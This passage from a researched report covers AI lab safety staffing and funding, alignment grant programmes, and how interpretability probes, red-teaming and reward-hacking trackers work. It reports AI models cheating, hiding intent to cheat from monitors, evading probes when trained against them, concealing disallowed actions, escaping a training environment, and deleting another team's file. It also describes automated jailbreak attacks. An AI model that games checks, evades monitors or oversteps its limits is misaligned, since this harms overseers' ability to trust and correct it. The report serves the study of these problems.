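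Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi whose posts on OpenAI came up earlier, reviewed the filing at length in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. His ten main takeaways include $131 billion on hand and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, but no safety budget. Mowshowitz writes a great deal about AI risk, so he would probably have listed a figure for safety spending if the filing gave one. He also thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has some reason to do that, because investors may see safety spending as money lost to them. The lack of a figure is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic spends little, especially since accounting rules do not generally make companies separate safety research from other research.

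Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for judging the company by its costly decisions. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of criticisms that included Anthropic's "massive" use of compute to speed up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, in which he listed decisions that he said had helped safety at a high commercial cost, including support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, strict safeguards against biological weapons, and a delay to the Mythos model. He considered the compute spending ordinary business.

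Amodei has a point, because relabeling jobs costs a company much less than delaying a product. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had cost Anthropic a lot, though he thought other considerations had compelled several of them. But the list doesn't show how much Anthropic invests in alignment, since a company could make all these sacrifices and still have a small alignment team. Supporting a law is policy work, and safeguards against bioweapons mainly stop people from misusing a model that is doing what it was asked.

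### A change of direction

A safety team can change what it works on without changing in size. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, announced such a change. For years its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components and working out how those components produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It is also trying other ways to describe how models think, at different levels of detail.

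One reason is that it may be getting harder to tell what a model is doing from what it writes. Developers catch much misbehaviour by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan a break-in without writing any of it down, a monitor that reads only text may miss the plan. The team wants monitors that read the model's internal activity directly.

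The team also has to explain what was happening inside Claude models when they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful and already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

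Google DeepMind had made the same shift a year earlier. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well.

Both changes moved effort within safety work rather than cutting it. They may well have made models already in use safer, and Anthropic's team is still doing some basic science. But two prominent teams have put less into an approach that might eventually have let people check a whole model from the inside. A monitor built for known kinds of misbehaviour could miss a kind that nobody has thought of. The counts above would not reflect the change, because Olson would presumably have counted the same researchers before and after it, and Gemini would probably have classed their papers as safety under either agenda.

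### Is alignment a rounding error?

Olson's phrase "rounding error" compares amounts of money, so the share of staff working on safety can't settle whether it is fair. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If 200 safety staff cost $1 million each, they would cost $200 million, or about 1.2% of that bill. The phrase would be fair if those staff used hardly any compute. If they used 5% of it, safety would cost about $1 billion, and the phrase would be hard to defend. Outsiders do not know which case is closer to the truth.

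The usual reply is that a count of safety jobs misses most safety work because product and training teams do it. There is good evidence that the work overlaps. Anthropic's alignment team develops methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and helps design the persona that customers interact with. Product engineers can also do alignment work. When they design training tasks that a coding agent can't pass by looking up stored answers, as Codex did with its C compiler, they are making the agent do what its users want.

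To raise the four labs' share from 3.4% to 10%, their other employees would have to do as much uncounted alignment work as about 730 full-time people. If 3,000 of those employees train models or build products, each would have to spend about a quarter of their time on alignment. That seems plausible if training a model to follow instructions counts, so 3.4% is probably too low an estimate for alignment in the broad sense.

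The reply is much weaker for research into aligning systems more capable than today's, which was Superalignment's job. A product team has customers to satisfy this year and little reason to study whether a model that doesn't exist yet would deceive its developers. Dedicated researchers do most of that work, and they are probably only some of the 373. For this research, 3.4% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and "rounding error" may be close to accurate.

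The table uses each source's own definition of "safety". The compute figures cover all purposes, because no lab appears to disclose what share of its compute goes to safety.

| Company | Measure | Figure | Date | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | Full-time safety staff | About 373 of more than 11,000 (3.4%) | March 2026 | Weak: Olson's estimate as relayed by Mentat, with no definition of a safety role |
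| OpenAI | Full-time safety staff | About 200 | March 2026 | Weak: same source |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Full-time safety staff | About 170 together | March 2026 | Very weak: the remainder after subtracting the other two labs |
| xAI | Full-time safety staff | Two or three | March 2026 | Weak, and many Grok researchers and engineers have left since February |
| Meta, Microsoft | Full-time safety staff | No known figure | – | – |
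| OpenAI | Safety share of blog posts | Rising | 2016–2025 | Fair for the trend, poor for comparing companies: *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* |
| Anthropic | Safety share of blog posts | Falling | 2021–2025 | Same study, which may miss work on the alignment team's own blog |
| Google DeepMind | Safety share of indexed papers | Rising slightly | 2023–2025 | Same study, but papers instead of posts |
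| Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Safety share of publications | Not in the study | – | – |
| OpenAI | Total compute | 1.74 million H100 equivalents | End of 2025 | Good: Epoch AI, from power figures OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | Total compute | More than 1 million | End of 2025 | Fair: Epoch AI, largely from a rival's memo |
| xAI | Total compute | 600,000 to 700,000 | End of 2025 | Fair: Epoch AI, mostly from known data centres |
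| Google DeepMind | Total compute | Slightly under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | End of 2025 | Weak: Epoch AI's best guess |
| Meta | Total compute of its frontier lab | Probably well under 2.3 million | End of 2025 | Weak: Epoch AI, from what the whole company owned |
| Microsoft | Total compute for its own frontier models | No known figure | – | – |

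## Who funds alignment work outside the labs?

Alignment researchers outside the labs get money from the labs themselves, governments, charitable donors and investors. A grant-maker usually gets published research in return and has little control once it has paid. An investor owns part of the provider and can later sell that stake, perhaps to a lab. A customer gets a service it has specified. Labs also give away compute and model access, which can cost them less than cash and leave the recipient's work dependent on the labs.

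### Grants from the labs

OpenAI launched its best-known grant programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in December 2023, five months after the Superalignment pledge. The programme offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. One of the topics OpenAI most wanted to fund was how weak supervisors could control stronger models, which its own team was also studying.

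OpenAI publicised and ran the $10 million programme, but a commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* said that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million. The $10 million is the amount offered, and there seems to be no public total of what researchers received.

In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pooled money with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, to set up the AI Safety Fund. It had just over $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, the second group of 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, received more than $5 million. Judging by the project titles, about half of the grants went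 to work on biological threats or cyberattacks, which mostly concerns misuse. One of the clearer alignment grants went to Apollo Research, for monitors that try to catch AI agents scheming without looking inside the model.

The AI Safety Fund restricted its first grants to research on deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Outside researchers could not use the money to study a model still inside a lab, such as the research model that escaped OpenAI's training environment in September 2026.

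The labs are also closer to the fund's management than they used to be. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, then took over. According to its *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks. There is no sign that the Forum has favoured friendly applicants, but an assessor hoping for a grant now has more reason to care what the labs think of its reports.

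### A government fund with lab money in it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and its backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. The other companies' contributions do not seem to be public.

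The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose its first recipients from more than 800 applications, submitted by 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged each application on criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the team's ability, then invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and 60 projects won funding. OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's grant, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026).

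Of the three programmes, this one makes recipients the most independent of the lab that funds them. OpenAI does not pick the recipients, and a recipient that annoyed OpenAI could still apply to the institute for more money. OpenAI could decline to contribute to the next round, but that would hurt all the applicants, not only its critics.

The winning projects include some that a lab would have little commercial reason to buy. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues a hidden agenda. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how the rules and information around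 an AI system affect what it does, including what it should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the result of training easier to predict.

In *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent researchers can explore a wider range of ideas. That is a sensible reason to fund outsiders, but it leaves the labs to do most of the work on the newest models, where outside checking would be most useful.

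It is unclear how much of the £27 million researchers have received. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the money as available. The UK AI Security Institute has since written on the project's website that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round. That would be an average of about £450,000 each, with a limit of £1 million. Research funders often pay awards in instalments, so some of this money may not have been paid yet.

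### Fellowships, compute and contracts

Labs also support individual researchers. OpenAI started a fellowship for outside safety research in April 2026. Anthropic's fellowship provides money, mentorship and compute, and its fellows usually publish their work, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). Google places students and fellows on its research teams for several months, though it doesn't always call the work alignment. Microsoft and Meta have expanded their grants and academic partnerships for AI research in general.

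A fellowship gives a lab research on topics it cares about and lets the lab see how someone works before offering them a job. This helps the lab recruit and probably helps the field, since newcomers get experience they could not easily get elsewhere. It also creates a staff tie, because a fellow may be hoping for a job at the lab.

Free compute can make a nonprofit more dependent on a lab than the compute's dollar value suggests. Suppose a lab gives a nonprofit with a $2 million budget $200,000 of credits for using the lab's models. The credits equal only a tenth of the budget, but if all the nonprofit's experiments use those models, losing the credits could stop its research until it found the money to pay for them. Access to unreleased models is even harder to replace, because no other donor can supply it.

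A contract gives the lab the most say over the work. The lab can decide what to test, set a deadline and negotiate who sees the result. Contract payments are ordinary sales, so they rarely appear in lists of safety funding. They may still be a large part of a startup's income.

### Investors who buy shares

Menlo Ventures, a venture firm with a large stake in Anthropic, launched the Anthology Fund with the company in July 2024. Menlo set aside $100 million to invest in AI startups, and Anthropic supplied credits for its models and contact with its staff. Menlo gets shares in the startups, while Anthropic gets more companies building on its models and an early look at their products. The fund's interests included trust and safety tools, infrastructure, business applications and consumer products, so only some of the $100 million could go to alignment.

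A startup in the Anthology Fund has an investor with much more at stake in Anthropic than in the startup, whether or not Anthropic itself is a shareholder. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. At that valuation, even 0.1% of the company would be worth $1.5 billion, 15 times the size of the whole Anthology Fund. If the startup found a serious fault in Claude, that investor would have a financial reason to hope the startup kept quiet.

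Corporate venture arms also have a motive to help their parent companies sell products. Salesforce, which owns Salesforce Ventures, sells AI agents to businesses, which will buy more agents if they trust them. An investment in alignment tooling could therefore increase Salesforce's sales as well as earn a return. Salesforce Ventures has also invested in Anthropic and, like Menlo, owns shares in Goodfire.

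General venture firms mainly want a startup to become very valuable. They have no reason to protect a lab unless they own shares in one, but they want an exit, and a lab may be the highest bidder. Funds with a stated safety purpose, such as Juniper Ventures and the Safe AI Fund, also choose companies for the good they might do. The UK AI Security Institute lists the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures among the backers of the Alignment Project, which gives grants and takes no shares. Their support suggests that they care about more than returns, although knowing the researchers who may found the next startups also has commercial value.

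A safety purpose should matter most when it conflicts with profit. Suppose a fund owns 20% of a startup that makes tools for inspecting models, and a lab offers $500 million for the company. If the startup refuses, it has a 40% chance of being worth $1 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. The fund can take $100 million now or keep a stake with an expected value of $80 million. A firm with no safety purpose would take the money. A safety fund might think keeping the inspector independent is worth the loss, but it would need the consent of its own backers, whom it has to repay. Whether they would consent depends on their agreements with the fund, which are usually private.

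### Charities that own lab shares

The OpenAI Foundation is by far the richest charity with a stated interest in alignment, and it controls OpenAI. It appoints the company's board and held about 26% of the shares after the company restructured in October 2025. A tax filing obtained by the New York Times valued the foundation's OpenAI shares and rights to further shares at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or 0.02% of the value of those holdings. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation began the year with only about $14 million and its wealth is almost entirely in shares.

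Grant-making has since grown quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across health, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. It therefore seems to be meeting that expectation, at least in approvals. The expected $1 billion includes early investments towards a $25 billion commitment, with no public deadline, for curing diseases and AI resilience.

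Much of the OpenAI Foundation's money goes to work other than alignment. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out its resilience plans in a spring 2026 essay, *Resilience in the age of AI*. He wrote that the early OpenAI team had thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment, but that the foundation now sees alignment as one part of the problem. The foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, covering biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and model safety. It did not give a breakdown, but an even split across the four areas would give model safety about $33 million, nearly as much as the whole Alignment Project. In October the foundation still offered the essay as its latest news on resilience. By then its health staff had announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, with examples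 of the recipients (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*).

Zaremba's essay calls for independent institutions to evaluate model safety. The foundation could afford to build some, but an evaluator that tested OpenAI's models would then be taking money from the organisation that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. The evaluator might still do honest work, but it would be hard to call it independent of OpenAI, even though both it and its funder were nonprofits.

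In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a charitable vehicle of its own, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At the valuation of the November listing, 5% is worth $75 billion. But Anthropic plans to keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company, and the only use it discussed at length for the fund was helping workers whose jobs AI affects. Outside alignment researchers may get a lot of this money or none.

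The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it doesn't have to give away a certain fraction of its wealth every year or make its tax returns public, as a nonprofit foundation in the US must. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told the news agency AFP that decisions stay with Anthropic and "transparency is voluntary", according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does.

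### Donors who got rich from the labs

The personal fortunes of Anthropic's founders and staff may matter more for outside alignment work than the company's fund. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Anthropic also matched early employees' share donations three to one, according to Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), and about half of its staff take part in donation matching. In a three-to-one match, the company contributes three quarters of the total, so a gift that looks personal may be largely corporate. Anthropic says that the pledges, the matching and its new fund together dedicate about a fifth of its shares to the public benefit. At the listing price, those shares are worth around $300 billion across all causes, and many of the donors care about AI safety.

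Older philanthropic money is less closely tied to the labs but not entirely separate from them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes mostly from Facebook. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, as did Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, had already awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects through its own AI safety programme when it announced its support for the Alignment Project.

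Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the labs' valuations. That seems too strong a description of past grants, since Redwood got its grant before either company had listed, but it is more convincing as a forecast. Berger's projection covers giving to all causes, and nobody knows how much would go to alignment.

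A nonprofit provider can't sell shares to a lab, but it can still depend on donors whose wealth is tied to one. For example, a donor with $1 billion in a lab's shares might give away 5% of that each year, including $1 million to an evaluator. If the evaluator publishes a damaging report and the shares fall by 2%, the donor's annual giving drops from $50 million to $49 million. If every grant is cut by the same percentage, the evaluator loses $20,000. The fall in share price alone therefore gives the evaluator little reason to soften the report. But a donor who disliked the report, perhaps after hearing complaints from friends at the lab, could withdraw the whole $1 million.

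Relying on donations from lab employees may not discourage an evaluator from criticizing the labs. People who donate to AI safety usually want someone to find the faults in AI systems, and many would be more annoyed by a timid report than by a harsh one. A rich employee who believes their own company is taking risks may be the evaluator's most loyal supporter. The harder problem is that these donors would all lose money at the same time if the labs' valuations collapsed. An evaluator that had spread its income across 50 lab employees could then lose most of it within a year, and it would be looking for new donors at the same time as everyone else in the field.

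### How much money is it?

The table separates promises from awards and payments. Several figures cover much more than alignment, and the rows overlap, so adding them up would not give a valid total for alignment funding.

| Source | Amount | What the figure means | Who chooses recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | Offered in December 2023; total paid unknown | OpenAI |
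| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Size of the fund; over $5 million paid to the second group | Meridian Institute at first; the Frontier Model Forum has run it since 2025 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | Awarded, according to its website; amount paid unknown | UK AI Security Institute, with outside reviewers |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme | Over $10 million | Awarded | Schmidt Sciences |
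| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | Awarded | Coefficient Giving |
| Anthology Fund | $100 million | Set aside to invest in AI startups of many kinds | Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | $41 million | Awarded, all causes | The foundation |
| OpenAI Foundation, eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | Approved, all causes; several hundred million paid | The foundation |
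| OpenAI Foundation, disease and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledge with no public deadline | The foundation |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares ($75 billion at listing) | Pledge, subject to stockholder approval | Anthropic |

The three grant programmes that labs helped to fund total about $56 million, including money from governments and philanthropists. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, put the company's annualised revenue in 2025 at more than $20 billion, or about $55 million a day. All three programmes, over nearly three years, therefore equalled about one day of OpenAI's revenue, and the company's own contribution to the Alignment Project equalled a little over three hours of it.

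OpenAI's revenue is not all profit, because the company spends heavily on chips and staff. The labs also do much of their alignment work themselves. But $56 million is small even compared with philanthropic funding, since a single grant from Coefficient to Redwood was nearly two thirds as large. The largest sums in the table are pledges of shares, and the labs, the charities that own their shares, and the people the labs have made rich will decide how much of that money reaches alignment researchers.

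## What do alignment startups sell, and how do their tools work?

Alignment startups mostly sell interpretability tools, red-teaming and monitoring. Interpretability tools examine a model's internals, red-teamers attack the model from the outside, and monitors check what it does in use. Some buyers are labs. Others are companies that build products on a lab's model or deploy AI agents, and they have little say in how the lab trained the model. Because there are only a handful of labs, a startup's mix of customers largely determines how much it would lose by offending a lab.

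### From activations to features

Goodfire, a San Francisco startup, sells a platform called Silico for examining and changing AI models. A customer brings a model and a problem, such as a chatbot that invents facts, and can get back an account of what the model has learned, a detector for the unwanted behaviour, or an altered model. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners. The tools need access to a model's internal numbers, which ordinary customers of ChatGPT or Claude don't get. The buyer must therefore be a lab, train its own model, or use one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

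A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts.

Researchers often untangle the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rebuild each list from a few entries in a long dictionary:

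x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and its f gives its strength at this token. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many patterns at once, so most f values are zero for any one token. Researchers call the patterns features. To label a feature, they collect the passages where it is strongest and look for what those passages have in common, usually with help from another AI model. Goodfire has released two sparse autoencoders for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* describes them as the first public ones for a true reasoning model.

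To change behaviour, an engineer can add a multiple of a feature's pattern to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. This is called steering. A feature's label is not enough to predict what steering will do. *Control Reinforcement Learning* points out that existing methods show which features are active but not which ones change the output when amplified. A feature that is strong in every passage about medicine might have no effect on the medical advice the model gives, so the buyer has to turn the feature up and down and check how the output changes.

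Goodfire also wants to use features to control what a model learns. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, gives the example of training a model on maths problems worked out in pirate slang, which makes it better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. By comparing a training update with the model's features, Goodfire can see that the update would strengthen both. Deleting the pirate part of the update fails because the model learns to represent pirate speech another way. McGrath writes that other algorithms can keep the maths and leave out the slang, though so far Goodfire's techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours.

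### Probes, and a test on invented facts

A probe is simpler than a sparse autoencoder and doesn't need a dictionary of features. To build one that detects false claims, researchers collect claims the model has made, have someone check them, and record the activations at each claim. They then fit a small classifier to the examples. In its simplest form it is

p = σ(w·x + c)

where w is a list of learned weights, c is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the claim is false. Running the probe costs very little because the model has already computed x.

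A model whose activations reveal a false claim could presumably have avoided making it, so it seems odd that this works. Goodfire suggests that ordinary training may reward making things up confidently, or that the parts of a model that check facts may be poorly connected to the parts that generate text. A probe can also learn the wrong pattern. If most of the false claims in its training examples are about obscure people, it may learn to detect obscurity rather than falsehood. A careful buyer would test it on subjects missing from those examples.

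Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google. Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards* describes the procedure:

1. Gemma answered prompts that called for many facts. Google's larger model Gemini 2.5, with web search, judged which claims were true and which corrections of false claims were good. The researchers trained the probes on these verdicts.
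2. One probe found the specific claims in each new answer, and another estimated whether each claim was false.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma wrote several possible corrections or retractions.
4. Two further probes graded them, one for corrections and one for retractions. The grades became the reward.

The training ran for about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. If Gemini had graded every correction with web search, the same money would have paid for three to five steps.

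The researchers had about 20,000 prompts in eight fields, including medicine, law and history, and set aside 999 for testing. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. If the original model made 100 false claims, about 42 would remain. Only about 10 of the 58 avoided claims disappeared because the trained model was less prone to making things up. About 35 were avoided because correcting a mistake early in an answer stopped the model from building on it, and the system corrected or withdrew the other 12 or 13 individually. To get the full reduction, the system had to write 32 candidates for each correction and use the probes to choose the best.

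Without the training, Gemma still hallucinated about 31% less when it was monitored by the same probes and corrected its answers as it wrote them. That is more than half the reduction from the full method. A customer could therefore get much of the benefit from monitoring and correction, without the training that alignment researchers dispute.

### Should anyone train a model against a detector?

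The objection is that training a model on a detector's output can make the detector unreliable. A lab may use a probe for deception because it has no other way to tell whether a model is honest. If the lab rewards the model whenever the probe detects no deception, the model can earn the same reward by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way that the probe misses.

Training models against a test can reduce a problem and still make a passing result less reassuring. Suppose 10% of a lab's candidate models are deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of those with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being deceptive. If the lab trains its models against the probe, half of the deceptive ones might become honest while the rest get better at evading detection, so that the probe catches only 30% of them. Only 5% of the models are now deceptive, but a model that passes has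 about a 3.6% chance of being deceptive.

There is some evidence for the worry. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped writing about it. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), two Stanford students, Yeung and Ramaswamy, studied a small model that solved arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe could tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when the probe's reading became part of the reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a related failure in robotics, where choosing actions that scored well on a robot model's internal features did not make the robot succeed more often. Neither of the last two results shows a model hiding anything, but they do show that a signal can be good for detection and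 still work badly as a target for optimisation.

McGrath accepts that the worry is reasonable and that naive versions of the method have this problem, but he says the details matter. Goodfire ran its reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma, which read the text that the model in training had written. The probes never measured the activations of the model in training, so that model could raise its score only by changing what it wrote. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, the hope was that the model would find it easier to learn not to hallucinate than to learn to evade detection.

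Goodfire then ran the same probes on the trained model's activations, and they worked as well as they had on the original model. They were still accurate enough to pick good corrections out of 32 candidates. If training had taught the model to disguise its false claims, the probes should have become less accurate.

A model can still cheat by learning to write false claims that the frozen copy misjudges, much as Codex learned to write a "compiler" that satisfied its tests. Goodfire's results suggest that this was not a large problem for hallucinations in a 12-billion-parameter model. They are much weaker evidence about deception in a frontier model, which might detect the monitoring and have a reason to evade it. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

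McGrath also suggests using one set of interpretability tools in training and a different set for testing. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly. A lab tests a finished model far less often, so it could use slower, more thorough methods, such as AI agents that investigate the model's internals. He says the idea is still hypothetical and notes that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others. Separate tools would help most if different organisations controlled them, so that no company reviewed its own work.

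### Red-teaming for sale

Red-teamers need much less access than interpretability researchers. The customer supplies a model or agent, often through the same interface its users have, and a list of things it must not do. The red-teamers report the attacks that worked and estimate how often they work.

Much of this work is now automated. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target model responds, and a third model scores how close the response came to breaking a rule. The attacker then revises its prompt and tries again, sometimes thousands of times. Haize Labs, a New York startup, specialises in this kind of testing. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan, which combines automated testing with prize contests for human red-teamers. In one contest with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 anonymous models to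 carry out 44 kinds of harmful action, according to Gray Swan (2025). About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the company paid out $171,800, or less than $3 per success.

The contests also give Gray Swan a supply of attacks to use on other models. Its co-founder Andy Zou said in a talk that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on a different model. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives two success rates that seem to contradict each other: attackers succeeded 100% of the time, and only one chat in 25 produced a violation. They are compatible if the first counts the agents or tasks that somebody eventually broke and the second counts single tries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

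1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the 2025 contest, each attempt had about a 3.4% chance of success, so an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have had about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and some models are much harder to break. Still, buyers can learn very little from a red-teaming report that gives a success rate without the number of attempts.

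A buyer can check every successful attack a red team reports by running it again. A claim that the model resisted attack is much harder to check, since the red team might not have been very good. The buyer could hire a second team and see what it finds that the first missed, or plant a weakness and see whether the team finds it.

### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan began publishing safety tests of named models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking in which 20 models act as agents in 25 scenarios. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

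"Cheating" here includes fooling a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
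| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance, but the order of neighbouring models is less certain. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over the best Gemini 4 model, at 8.0%, may be small. Scores also vary widely within one company, as Google made both the worst model in the test and one that cheated about an eighth as often.

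Any such test depends on how well the tester recognises cheating. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds known loopholes into the tasks so that software can detect for certain when an agent uses one. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers from training on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair.

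Some of the labs that Gray Swan ranks are almost certainly its customers. The company's announcement, in IT Business Net's *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement* (2026), refers to years of evaluation work with frontier labs and contrasts the public tests with "private evaluations conducted for AI labs", but doesn't name the labs that pay for these. The ranking includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the developers of the open models. It is hard to see who the customers could be if none of these companies is one.

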